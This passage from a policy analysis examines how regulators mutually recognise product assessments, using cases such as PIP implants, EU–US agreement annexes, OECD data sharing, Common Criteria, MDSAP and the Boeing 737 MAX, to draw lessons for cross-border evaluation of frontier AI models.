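The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants that carried the CE mark. To use the mark, PIP needed a positive assessment from a notified body, and in 1997 it hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland for the assessment. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its approved documents. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP's implants.

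TÜV Rheinland visited the implant manufacturer PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. Its task was to assess PIP's quality system and the implant's design documents, and then to check periodically that PIP was following the approved system. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the certifier.

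A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The German courts rejected Schmitt's claim, but French appeal courts found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

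The EU's 2017 medical device rules require notified bodies to visit each manufacturer they certify unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. Before this change, a regulator in another country could have confirmed that PIP's certificate was genuine and that its assessor was properly designated without learning anything about what was in the implants.

### When certification changed conduct

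Surprise checks made deception harder in Gujarat, but they depended on having something definite to measure. An engineering college could sample the same chimney as the auditor and compare the two readings. Two honest auditors could still disagree about whether a plant's management process was adequate, and management-system certificates are open to this problem. In capability evaluations, if a second team finds a weaker ability in a frontier model, the first team may have exaggerated, or the second may have prompted the model less skilfully. Repeat tests of developers' results would therefore need a record of the prompts, tools and model version the first team used.

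Some frontier practices are also easier to check without warning than others. An assessor with an ordinary customer account could test a released model's safeguards unannounced. To test an unreleased model or inspect the security of its weights, the assessor would need the developer's cooperation, which would give the developer time to prepare.

The evidence on who should pay auditors is less clear. Gujarat's auditors became more honest when they no longer depended on the plants for their fees, but they also faced repeat checks and could later earn bonuses for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees alone would have achieved much, because unsupervised auditors could have kept the money. In the United States, Potoski and Prakash found better compliance among ISO 14001 facilities even though companies there pay their own auditors. But government inspectors also visited those facilities,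 about once a year on average in the mid-1990s, and could punish violations regardless of the auditor's report. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would work as well under weaker regulation. In a country without such inspectors, frontier developers would be checked only by the auditors they hired.

Even accurate audits need consequences to change what firms do. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or disconnect its electricity, and plants cleaned up where that threat was real. ISO 14001 has annual audits but, according to Potoski and Prakash, no apparent means of punishing members who fall short. Nor does it require members to show better compliance to keep their certificates. If a frontier developer could fail an audit and still release its model, even an honest auditor would give it little reason to change its plans. A government that accepts audits from abroad has to consider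 this too, because the developer's home regulator may be the only one with the power to delay a release.

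## How do governments come to accept each other's product assessments?

A government that accepts a foreign assessor's reports usually wants to be able to check on the assessor and to stop accepting the reports if it loses confidence. Mutual recognition agreements provide for both. They are binding treaties, but most cover only who may do the assessing and leave each country's safety rules unchanged.

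Under full mutual recognition, a company may sell in one country anything it may lawfully sell in the other (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005, *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*). The importing country in effect hands authority over the product to the exporting country, always on agreed conditions. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, found that governments recognise each other's rules in this way only inside the EU and between Australia and New Zealand. Both arrangements rest on unusually deep economic integration and shared political institutions. The 130 or more ordinary agreements cover only assessments.

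Countries also accept foreign rules without an agreement. Nicolaidis and Shaffer point out that the United States imported Korean computer chips without asking whether the factories met American environmental standards. Importing countries traditionally regulated the product and left the production process to the exporter's government. Many frontier safety requirements concern the production process, such as how a developer tests a model before release or guards its weights. A government that applies them to foreign developers is therefore regulating matters it would once have left to the developer's home country.

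### What each side promises

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) between the European Community and the United States makes a good test case, because the same general rules applied to six annexes that turned out very differently. Suppose a laboratory in Munich wants to test radio equipment for the American market:

1. A German public authority checks the laboratory against American criteria, and the European side proposes it to the United States.
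2. The United States has 60 days to confirm or oppose the proposal. If it disputes the laboratory's competence with documented evidence, or asks for 30 more days to check that evidence, the laboratory stays off the list.
3. Once on the list, the laboratory tests equipment against American rules, and the American regulator accepts the results without repeating the tests.
4. The German authority keeps auditing the laboratory. If the United States comes to doubt it, the two sides discuss the reasons in a joint committee, and the laboratory can reply. If they still disagree after two rounds of ten days each, the United States can have the laboratory suspended.

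The joint committee decides unanimously, but if it deadlocks over a laboratory, the side with doubts prevails and the laboratory is kept off the list or removed from it. Each side also keeps the right to set its own level of protection and to pull any dangerous product from its market, as long as it gives its reasons within 15 days. There is no court or arbitrator. A side that loses market access because the other has broken its promises can ask for talks, suspend its own obligations in that sector, or leave with six months' notice.

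These terms largely address the objection that mutual recognition hands safety decisions to foreigners. They also leave few ways to deal with a regulator that does not want to cooperate.

| Annex | Who does the assessing | Planned trial period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment; electromagnetic compatibility (two annexes) | Laboratories and certifiers | 24 months | In operation |
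| Electrical safety | Laboratories | Start tied to the telecommunications annex | EU suspended its obligations in January 2003 |
| Recreational craft | Certifiers | 18 months | Not in operation since 2006 |
| Medical devices | Mostly private assessors | Three years | Never became operational |
| Medicines manufacturing | Government inspectors | Three years | In operation since November 2017, under a new annex |

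In 2016, before the new medicines annex, Correia de Brito and colleagues found that two of the EU–US agreement's six annexes were working, covering about a fifth of the trade the two sides had expected. They add that governments rarely report on how their agreements work. The EU–US agreement is unusually well documented, so its record may not be typical.

### Telecommunications equipment and electrical safety

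During the trial period for telecommunications equipment, each regulator had to examine test reports from the other side's designated laboratories and answer applicants within six weeks. It could ask for more information only where a report had gaps or departed from the rules. The joint committee amended these transitional arrangements and then listed the first assessors, according to the US trade representative's office's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions*. On 17 January 2001 the office announced an agreement to reduce barriers to trade in telecommunications and electronics products.

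Correia de Brito and colleagues give two reasons why telecommunications and electronics dominate mutual recognition agreements around the world. Equipment from different countries has to work together, which gives regulators a reason to cooperate, and companies with international supply chains lose money when approvals are slow or uncertain. In December 1998 the US Federal Communications Commission also decided to let private certifiers approve equipment that it had previously approved itself, which made accepting a European certifier a smaller step. It probably helped that different laboratories can measure radio emissions with calibrated instruments and get nearly the same result.

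Electrical safety also relies on standard laboratory tests, but the annex covering it failed. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires an approved independent laboratory to certify most electrical equipment used in workplaces. OSHA staff inspect each laboratory before approving it and audit it every year. Under the annex, OSHA was to rely on European authorities for the on-site reviews of European laboratories. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003* suspended the EU's obligations on the grounds that the United States had not followed the agreed procedures for recognising European laboratories. The Council objected in particular that OSHA had not relied on the European on-site reviews, and noted that "numerous consultations" had brought no solution.

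The annex called for a bigger change in the United States than in the EU. Manufacturers could already sell most electrical goods in Europe on their own declaration that the goods were safe, so American laboratories' reports mattered there mainly if a European authority challenged a product. European manufacturers, however, had to use an approved laboratory to sell to American workplaces. The agreement did not change OSHA's legal duties and committed the agency only to "consider" changes to law and regulation.

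Those duties came up again when the European Commission asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' declarations for electrical products. OSHA refused in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010). Before it could change its rules, it had to find substantial evidence that the new system would give workers "a high degree of protection", and nobody had supplied valid injury statistics. OSHA stressed that it was not calling the European system deficient for Europe. The European industry association Orgalim was still asking for a new agreement in *Conformity Assessment for Machinery and Electrical Equipment* (2023).

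A promise to accept foreign assessments depends on the agency that has to keep it. If the law requires a regulator to satisfy itself that a laboratory is competent, a trade agreement does not remove that duty unless legislators change the law. An agreement on frontier AI could have the same problem if trade or foreign ministries negotiated it without the bodies that would have to rely on the assessments.

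### Medical devices and medicines

Under the annex on medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was to accept the work of private companies. According to the FDA's (2008) manual for its inspectors, this annex relied on inspections by non-government firms that member states' authorities recognised, while the medicines annex relied on the equivalence of the authorities themselves. To qualify, each firm had to submit enough adequate reports over three years, and both sides had to agree that it had done so. The FDA could still decline to endorse a report if, for instance, it found serious inconsistencies.

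TACD, a coalition of American and European consumer organisations, objected to the arrangement. Its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) called it unacceptable to shift a regulator's duties to private entities in another country. The coalition also feared that such agreements would make procedures harder to improve later, because each side's system would be tied to the other's.

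The annex also offered little benefit. Product evaluations at first covered only lower-risk devices, such as examination gloves, hearing aids and dental drills, and excluded the highest-risk class unless both sides agreed to add a product. A European assessor that spent years qualifying would have gained the right to review products on which the FDA spent relatively little effort. This may help explain why the annex never became operational, although the reliance on private firms was probably also an obstacle.

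For medicines, government inspectors visit factories to check good manufacturing practice, the rules for making, testing and storing drugs. The 1998 annex defined two systems as equivalent if an inspection under one gave enough information to judge whether a factory met the other's requirements, even if their procedures differed. After joint inspections and training, each side would "normally" endorse reports from authorities on an agreed list, though it could ask questions, request a new inspection or, as a last resort, carry out its own.

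The United States and the EU signed an agreement in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections, but after three years they still had no working system. The FDA had to assess every European authority separately, and the agreement's annex required this work only as far as resources allowed. Progress came after Congress gave the FDA express power in 2012 to recognise foreign inspections. From May 2014, American and European officials audited each other's inspection systems, and FDA staff observed European inspectorates auditing one another. The two sides agreed a new annex in March 2017. The FDA's recognition of the first eight national authorities took effect that November, and it recognised the last of the EU's 28, Slovakia's, in July 2019.

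The FDA and the EU now trust each other's reports on conditions in drug factories, but each still decides for itself whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell. Factory conditions are a narrower question, which inspectors can investigate on site. Similarly, a government might rely on a foreign institute's report of what a frontier AI model could do in a test, while deciding for itself whether the risk was acceptable.

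A handful of annexes between two partners is too few to show which features matter most, but both successes involved a regulator with clear authority to accept foreign work. The time they took is a bigger problem for AI, because developers release several generations of models in the three years that the 1998 agreement allowed for building confidence. An AI agreement would have to cover assessors rather than particular models or tests, and it would need a way to check that those assessors stay competent as methods change.

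### How Switzerland lost its recognition

Trust between regulators can also break down for reasons unrelated to safety. Swiss and EU companies sold medical devices in each other's markets under a 1999 agreement that relied on equivalent rules as well as recognised assessors. On 26 May 2021, a new EU medical device regulation replaced the laws the agreement covered, so the two sides needed to update it.

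The EU refused a full update unless Switzerland also concluded a much broader agreement on how it would follow EU law, apply state aid rules and settle disputes. The European Commission's *Notice to Stakeholders* (2021) calls the matter "fundamentally a level playing field issue" and contains no complaint about Swiss assessors or devices. In March the EU offered to keep existing certificates valid until May 2024 at the latest, but the two sides did not agree in time. On the day the new regulation took effect, the Swiss government decided not to sign the broader agreement, according to the law firm Streichenberg.

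Certificates from Swiss assessors immediately lost their validity in the EU, including those for devices already on sale. Swiss manufacturers needed a representative inside the EU, and EU assessors for new medium- and high-risk devices. Switzerland chose to keep accepting existing certificates from EU assessors. Recognition for laboratory diagnostics, such as blood tests, lapsed a year later, according to Swiss Medtech's *Notice from the European Commission* (2022). In February 2026, the EU's Council approved the signing of a broad package of agreements that may restore recognition, according to Chambers' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland* (2026).

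Switzerland had aligned its rules with the EU's, and the two sides had cooperated on market surveillance for two decades. The EU was by far the larger market, so it could make recognition depend on other demands. A developer that relied on a similar agreement to sell a frontier model abroad could lose access because of a dispute over tariffs or migration, even if neither the model nor its assessor had changed.

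### How accreditors recognise one another

A network of national accreditation bodies, some private and some public, operates beneath the treaties and does not depend on governments agreeing with each other. These bodies check laboratories and certifiers. To join the network's recognition arrangement, an accreditor lets a team from other accreditors evaluate it against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17011. The team reviews the accreditor's files and watches its staff assess a laboratory. If the accreditor passes, the other signatories treat its accreditations as equivalent to their own. It is re-evaluated every few years.

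For about 25 years there were two such arrangements. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered testing, calibration and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered the certification of management systems, products and people. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over the work of both and launched its own recognition arrangement (Global ACI, 2026). Accreditors from most large economies, including China, take part. Singapore's accreditor, SAC, told its clients that existing accreditations remained valid and that they could keep using the old ILAC and IAF marks during the transition.

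UKAS, Britain's national accreditor, describes the network's principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere" in *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026). This is close to accurate for accreditors, because signatories undertake to recognise each other's accreditations and to encourage others to do the same. But regulators do not sign the arrangement, so a Japanese ministry does not have to accept a German laboratory's test report just because Germany's accreditor has signed. Under the WTO's TBT Agreement, the ministry must take accreditation into account but can still decide whether to accept the report.

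A regulator can go further and write the arrangement into its own rules. Within the EU, a 2008 regulation requires national authorities to accept certificates from assessors accredited in another member state, if the accreditor has passed its peer evaluation. Without such a law, a regulator can keep considerable discretion, as OSHA did under the 1998 agreement. A European laboratory that followed the relevant international guides was considered consistent with American requirements, but it still had to go through OSHA's own procedures before it could join the list.

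Accreditation also covers only the methods named in its scope. A laboratory accredited to test software for security flaws has not shown that it can test whether a model can help design a pathogen. Kuch and Kirmes suggest that laboratories may need standard reference datasets as well as agreed test methods. Accreditors could begin sooner with audits of AI management systems, for which a standard already exists.

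### What the EU's AI Act offers assessors from other countries

The EU's AI Act allows for mutual recognition in its rules on high-risk systems. Article 39, which has applied since 2 August 2025, lets an assessor established outside the EU do the work of a notified body if the EU has concluded an agreement with the assessor's country. Without one, even a fully accredited laboratory cannot qualify. The assessor must also either meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance".

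Recital 127 of the EU's AI Act says the European Commission should actively explore international instruments for recognising foreign assessments, and pursue mutual recognition agreements in particular. Recitals explain a law's aims and help courts interpret it, but they do not create obligations, so no foreign government can insist on negotiations. In a later proposal to amend the Act, the Commission also acknowledged delays within the EU in designating national authorities and conformity assessment bodies, the organisations that check whether products meet the Act's requirements.

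None of this applies directly to general-purpose models. Article 39 belongs to Chapter III of the Act, which covers high-risk systems, while the duties for general-purpose models are in Chapter V. The Act defines conformity assessment as showing that a high-risk system meets the requirements of Chapter III. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but no notified body certifies that they have done so. The Commission supervises these developers and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

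A foreign assessor might still encounter a general-purpose model inside a high-risk system. If a company built facial-recognition software on such a model and needed a notified body to assess it, an assessor authorised under Article 39 could examine the software and whatever the company had documented about the model. The assessor would check whether the software identified people accurately and resisted tampering. It would have no reason to test whether the underlying model could help someone plan a cyberattack, and its certificate would not count towards the model developer's duties.

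For those duties the EU would need a separate arrangement, and the medicines annex is a better pattern for it than the device annex. The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself, so its natural partner would be a public body abroad that tests models, as the FDA's partners were public inspectorates. The two could observe each other's evaluations, agree on what a report must contain, and keep the right to repeat a test if they doubted a report. The Commission could start informally by reading a foreign institute's report as evidence, but it would need a firmer legal basis to promise a developer that it wouldn't ask for the same test again.

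## How have regulators shared technical evaluations and audits?

A regulator can take data, audit reports or verdicts from its counterparts abroad. Data record what a laboratory did and measured, an audit report sets out what an auditor found inside a company, and a verdict is the conclusion that a product meets the requirements or is safe to sell. A regulator still has to reach its own conclusion from data or a report, but when it accepts a verdict it relies on somebody else's. For a frontier model, the data would be the prompts, transcripts and scores from a capability evaluation, and the verdict might be that the model is safe enough to release.

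Chemical regulators share data and some medical device regulators share audit reports, while governments that certify IT products or aircraft share verdicts. If verdicts are harder to share, the schemes for IT products and aircraft should have had more trouble than those for chemicals and medical devices. Governments might also recognize fewer of each other's verdicts when a mistake could do more harm, since a wrong verdict on an airliner can kill far more people than one on a glider.

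### Chemical safety tests

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, began joint work on chemicals in 1971, starting with a few known hazards such as mercury. By the mid-1970s thousands of new chemicals were entering the world market each year, and governments decided they needed common ways to test them. In 1981 they adopted a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD).

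A pesticide company spends about €21.5 million testing one new active ingredient for effects on health and the environment, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system, the company can test the ingredient once and use the data in every participating country. The laboratory must follow an OECD Test Guideline, which describes how to run a particular test, and Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a set of rules on how to plan, record and archive a study. If it does, every participating government must accept the data for its own assessment.

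Each government decides for itself whether to approve a pesticide. Two governments can read the same study of its toxicity in rats and reach opposite decisions, perhaps because farmers in one country would spray more of it. The OECD's *Guidance for Receiving Authorities on the Review of the GLP Status* explains how to check that a study followed Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), but it does not cover how to interpret the data or assess the risk.

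Each country runs a programme that inspects its own laboratories, and inspectors from other OECD countries evaluate each programme on site every ten years. The OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes* notes that countries need not accept data from a country whose programme has not passed. A regulator that doubts a study can ask the laboratory's home government to audit it or inspect the laboratory. Before MAD, the regulator would have had to send its own inspectors abroad. Companies can tell the OECD's secretariat when a government rejects a study that it should have accepted.

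MAD is legally binding, although it rests on decisions of the OECD's governing council rather than a chemicals treaty. The OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data* explains that such decisions bind every member that does not abstain. A 1997 decision opened the system to non-members, and seven have joined fully: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. China, a very large chemical producer, is not among them.

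The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that its chemical safety programme, of which Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) is the core, saves governments and industry about €309 million a year after costs. It also spares about 32,700 laboratory animals. Avoiding repeat tests saves €207 million on pesticides, €61 million on biocides such as disinfectants, and €45 million on new industrial chemicals. The programme costs less than €9 million to run.

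These figures depend on the OECD's estimate, based on surveys of companies, that without the programme a second country would reject 30 per cent of foreign test data on industrial chemicals and 35 per cent of the data on new pesticides and biocides. Nobody can check those percentages, and the OECD has an interest in showing that its programme is worth the money. The savings figures may also be too low, because they leave out sales lost to delays, which industry sources thought could be about as large as the savings on tests.

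Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system, governments must accept each other's test data, but they can choose whether to use each other's reviews of it. Reviewing all the data on a new pesticide and writing the report takes a government 1.95 person-years. Starting from another country's report saves 1.02 person-years, so the government still does nearly half the work itself.

### Security certificates for IT products

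The Common Criteria are an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The vendor lists its product's security features, a laboratory checks those claims, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. In 2018, the Spanish laboratory Applus gave a "pass" verdict to software from Panda Security, according to a certification report in the sec-certs database. The certification body belonged to Spain's intelligence service.

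Certificates usually state an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. The level describes how closely the evaluators looked, and a higher one does not mean that the product has more or better security features:

- At EAL1, evaluators test whether the product does what its documents claim.
- At EAL2, they also study its basic design, check the vendor's own tests and look for weaknesses that an unsophisticated attacker could use.
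- At EAL3, they add checks on how the vendor develops the product.
- At EAL4, they examine the detailed design and some of the source code.
- At EAL5 to EAL7, the vendor has to describe the design in increasingly formal terms, up to mathematical proof.

Governments accept each other's certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. The arrangement has no legal force, and each government still decides which certified products to buy. Members periodically assess one another's certification bodies. An earlier version from May 2000 covered certificates up to EAL4.

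In September 2014, 26 governments ratified a narrower version. After a three-year transition, members had to recognise certificates automatically only up to EAL2 unless the evaluation followed a "collaborative protection profile". Governments, vendors and laboratories write each profile together, listing common security requirements and tests for one kind of product. An evaluation that follows one can earn recognition up to EAL4. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's IT security authority, BSI, adds that the evaluators must use the profile strictly as intended.

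In a statement in Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025), the members explained that they wanted evaluation results to be "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective", and wanted to raise the general security of certified products without making them more expensive or delaying their release. Comparability probably matters most. Under the old arrangement, the vendors of two similar firewalls could make different claims about them, and two laboratories could examine them in different ways, so their EAL4 certificates could mean rather different things. Deeper evaluations also leave more to the evaluator's judgement, so these differences would tend to grow with the evaluation level.

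All the members supported common profiles, but two objected to the EAL2 limit on all other evaluations, according to Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012). The testing laboratory atsec (2012) also objected, predicting that governments wanting a deeper evaluation would have to go outside the arrangement and that vendors might have to put one product through several national evaluations to meet identical requirements. atsec has a commercial interest in the limit, but it is not obvious whether the limit would help or hurt its business, since repeated evaluations would bring laboratories more work.

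A smaller group of European governments, including Spain, Finland and Norway, had its own agreement, SOG-IS (2010). Its members also accepted each other's higher-level evaluations of smart cards and a few similar products.

The wider arrangement had grown to 36 member countries by August 2025. But many newcomers joined only to accept certificates, and the number of members with schemes for issuing them rose just from 17 in 2013 to 18 in March 2023. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019, saying that evaluations of individual products were becoming less relevant to security as a whole and that few developers wanted them. New Zealand stopped in 2021. Both countries still accept other members' certificates. Members also decided that from June 2019 they would archive certificates after five years, because evaluations of software become outdated.

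### One audit for several medical device regulators

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), an auditor visits a manufacturer and examines its quality management system for the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States at once. The auditor usually works for a private company. The audit follows ISO 13485, the management-system standard for medical devices, and adds each country's additional requirements. According to FDA training material, auditors have to know details such as Australia's recall procedure and Brazil's manufacturing rules. The consultancy Johner Institute notes that the program standardises audits and audit reports but lets manufacturers keep their own documentation style.

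The regulators recognise the auditing companies themselves, using common requirements for competence and training. They then use the reports in different ways:

- Canada has required manufacturers to take part since 2019 and accepts the report and certificate as evidence that they meet its quality rules for a device licence. It is the only country to make the program compulsory, according to the software vendor MasterControl.
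- Brazil's regulator analyses the report when it assesses a manufacturer's production practices. Auditors grade each failing from 1 to 5. For grades 1 to 3 the manufacturer needs a satisfactory plan to fix the problem, and for grades 4 and 5 it must already have fixed it, as Qualio's *Your complete guide to the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* explains.
- Japan's regulators feed the report into their own inspections of quality systems.
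- The American FDA can use the report in place of a routine inspection, but it can still send its own inspectors if it suspects a problem.
- Australia's regulator relies on the reports to cut its own inspections while keeping its powers of oversight.

The regulators do all of this without a treaty, each acting under its own country's law. The World Health Organization observes the program and intends to use the reports where it can when it vets devices, according to the FDA (2022).

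The program has succeeded where the medical device annex of the 1998 EU–US agreement failed. Both relied on private assessors, so using them was probably not an insurmountable problem in itself. In MDSAP, the regulators choose the auditors together, so the FDA does not have to trust a company just because a European government nominated it. The auditors also examine only how a manufacturer works, whereas the assessors under the 1998 annex would have evaluated some of the devices as well.

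Manufacturers' participation is weak evidence that the audits are good, because companies that want to sell in Canada must take part. A common audit also does not prevent auditors from missing fraud, as they did at the implant maker PIP. If an auditor missed a similar fraud under MDSAP, five regulators could be relying on the same mistaken report.

### Aircraft certificates and the Boeing 737 MAX

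OpenAI has cited aviation as a model for AI, and aviation authorities rely heavily on each other. The authority in the country where a company designs an aircraft examines the design first and issues a type certificate. Authorities elsewhere then "validate" the certificate by issuing their own after repeating as much of the work as they think necessary.

Under a 2011 agreement between the EU and the United States, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) repeated less and less of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) evaluation of American aircraft. Patrick Ky, then EASA's executive director, described this gradual reduction to the European Parliament, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). The FAA had meanwhile delegated some of its own checks to Boeing employees, so by relying on the FAA, EASA was also relying on Boeing's staff to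 protect European passengers.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

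Other authorities did not wait for the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and EASA banned it from European airspace on 12 March. The FAA followed on 13 March. EASA then set four conditions for the aircraft's return, which Ky described to the European Parliament in AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019):

1. EASA would approve every design change itself, without delegating any of the work to the FAA.
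2. It would review other safety-critical systems on the aircraft, including areas that it had previously left to the FAA.
3. It would have to understand both accidents completely.
4. Flight crews would need adequate training.

About 20 EASA experts worked on the review, and by September 2019 they had gone through more than 500 documents and actions. They specified 70 test points for flights and simulators, such as a failure of the sensor that had given MCAS false readings. Ky also admitted that an agency with 800 staff could not examine every software analysis that manufacturers produce in detail. EASA could not review every aircraft as closely as it reviewed this one in a crisis.

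The FAA also invited foreign authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) drew on experts from nine of them, including China's and the EU's. The FAA had certified the MAX as a modified version of an older aircraft, so some of the design had to meet only the rules in force in 1967. The reviewers found that the FAA had followed its procedure for modified aircraft, which worked for separate changes but did not adequately address how the changes added up and affected each other. They warned that, as systems grow more complex, an aircraft can comply with every applicable rule and still be unsafe.

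Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the review also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists, that they knew too little about MCAS, and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees who approved designs on the FAA's behalf. A foreign authority that saw only the finished certificate would have been unlikely to notice these problems. Ky said that EASA had not audited the FAA or its certification of the MAX. He later conceded that EASA had been "not doing enough" to assess American aircraft independently, according to Travel Weekly's *Boeing 737 Max failings mean safety process will never be same*.

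The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. EASA cleared it in January 2021 after carrying out its own flight tests. By then, Canada and Brazil had also approved it, but China had not.

The FAA and EASA have since selectively rebuilt much of their reliance on each other. *Low-risk Part 23-27 Aircraft* (Daeschler, 2024), a letter from EASA's certification director to the FAA, set out a simpler process for gliders, balloons, small conventional aeroplanes and small helicopters. The authority that certifies one of these aircraft checks it against both sides' rules. The other reviews only the flight manual, the maintenance instructions and the data on noise and emissions, and leaves the remaining findings to its counterpart. In an annex updated in February 2026, the two authorities set a goal of eventually accepting such aircraft automatically. They want to spend the time saved on innovative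 and higher-risk projects.

An earlier plan aimed to make validation a formality for large airliners too, but they are no longer part of that goal, at least for now. EASA and FAA's *Bilateral Enhancement Roadmap* (2023) lists the aim as unfinished, and its own programme for 2023 to 2027 covers only smaller aeroplanes, smaller helicopters and engines. According to SourceHere, a network of national aviation authorities plans to start validating electric air taxi designs jointly by July 2027, because updating agreements between pairs of countries takes too long.

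Validation can also become part of a trade dispute. On 29 January 2026, President Donald Trump threatened to decertify all Canadian-made aircraft because Canada had not approved several Gulfstream business jets. The FAA did not appear to have the legal power to revoke certificates for economic reasons, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump threatens Canada with aircraft tariffs, decertification over Gulfstream approvals*. Bloomberg Government's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026) reported that Canada approved the remaining models less than four weeks later. The timing gives other authorities reason to wonder whether Canada cut its review short, though it does not prove that it did.

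### Do data and reports last better than verdicts?

| | Chemical tests | IT security | Device audits | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What regulators share | Test data | Certificates | Audit reports | Type certificates |
| Who checks the evaluators | National inspectors, whom foreign inspectors evaluate | Certification bodies, which assess each other | The five regulators together | The certifying authority; its partners have a duty to maintain confidence in it |
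| What stays national | The decision about risk | The choice of what to buy | Licences, product reviews and enforcement | The final certificate and the power to ground aircraft |
| Legal basis | Binding OECD decisions | Non-binding arrangement | Each country's own law | Binding agreements between pairs of countries or with the EU |
| Record | Wider membership and larger savings | Narrower recognition since 2014, more members | In use; compulsory in Canada | Reliance broke down in 2019, then returned for low-risk aircraft |

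The record broadly fits the idea that arrangements for sharing data and audit reports last better than those for sharing verdicts. Governments have extended MAD to more countries and more types of test since 1981, and MDSAP has gone from a pilot to a condition of selling in Canada. Both schemes for sharing verdicts had to be scaled back. Legal force does not explain the difference, because each pair includes one binding and one non-binding scheme.

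Four cases can't settle the matter, though, and the comparison favors shared data because its failures are harder to trace. When an airliner crashes, investigators can trace the cause to a particular system and approval. A harmful chemical may take decades to injure people, and few would connect their illness to a faulty study. MAD may have lasted partly because nothing has tested it as the crashes tested aviation. MDSAP is also much younger than the other three schemes.

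Still, arrangements to share data could plausibly last longer than arrangements to accept another regulator's verdict, because a dispute about a verdict easily becomes a dispute about the regulator that gave it. A regulator that begins to doubt a pesticide can reinterpret the study it already holds and change its decision without accusing anyone abroad of bad faith. When EASA began to doubt the MAX, it had to ask for documents on systems that it had left to the FAA, and its new review implied that the FAA had failed.

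The evidence is more mixed on whether higher stakes make governments rely on each other less. Aviation authorities rely on each other most for balloons and gliders and least for airliners. The 1998 device annex also left out the riskiest class of device. But MAD covers pesticides, some of them highly toxic, and governments cannot reject a study because the chemical is dangerous. When stakes are high, governments seem reluctant to accept each other's verdicts but still willing to accept each other's data.

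How readily regulators accept each other's evaluations also depends on how new the technology is and whether they have first agreed on methods. A small aeroplane with a hybrid or battery-powered engine does not qualify for the simpler process between EASA and the FAA, even if it carries only two people. Governments that stopped recognising EAL4 certificates in general kept recognising them where a common profile specified what every laboratory had to test.

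Governments are unlikely to accept each other's verdicts that a frontier model is safe to release, because the stakes are high, the technology is new and test methods are unsettled. They could more realistically start by accepting each other's evaluation data. To copy MAD, they would need an agreed guideline for each test and a standard like GLP for evaluators. Joint testing by government AI institutes could help them write both.

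Sharing full test records poses a problem for frontier AI that chemical regulators mostly avoid, because a full record of a test for biological weapons capabilities might contain the instructions the test was meant to detect. Governments might therefore share their conclusions more readily than the underlying data, even though the conclusions alone would be less useful to recipients. They could perhaps share full records within a small group and summaries more widely, much as European governments recognised deeper security evaluations among themselves.

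An audit of a developer's management process would avoid most of this difficulty. The auditor could report who approved a release, whether the developer ran the tests it had promised and how it responded to the results, without describing how to make anything dangerous. Each regulator that read the report would still have to judge whether those were the right tests.

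## What do AI management-system standards require of a frontier developer?

In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that auditors can use to assess how an organisation manages its AI systems. It applies to any organisation that builds, sells or uses AI, so a hospital with one diagnostic tool and a company that trains frontier models can both be certified.

The standard has the same structure as ISO's other management-system standards. As Vaidya (2026), in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, sets out, Clauses 4 to 10 contain the management system and an annex lists controls. In plain words, the organisation must do the following:

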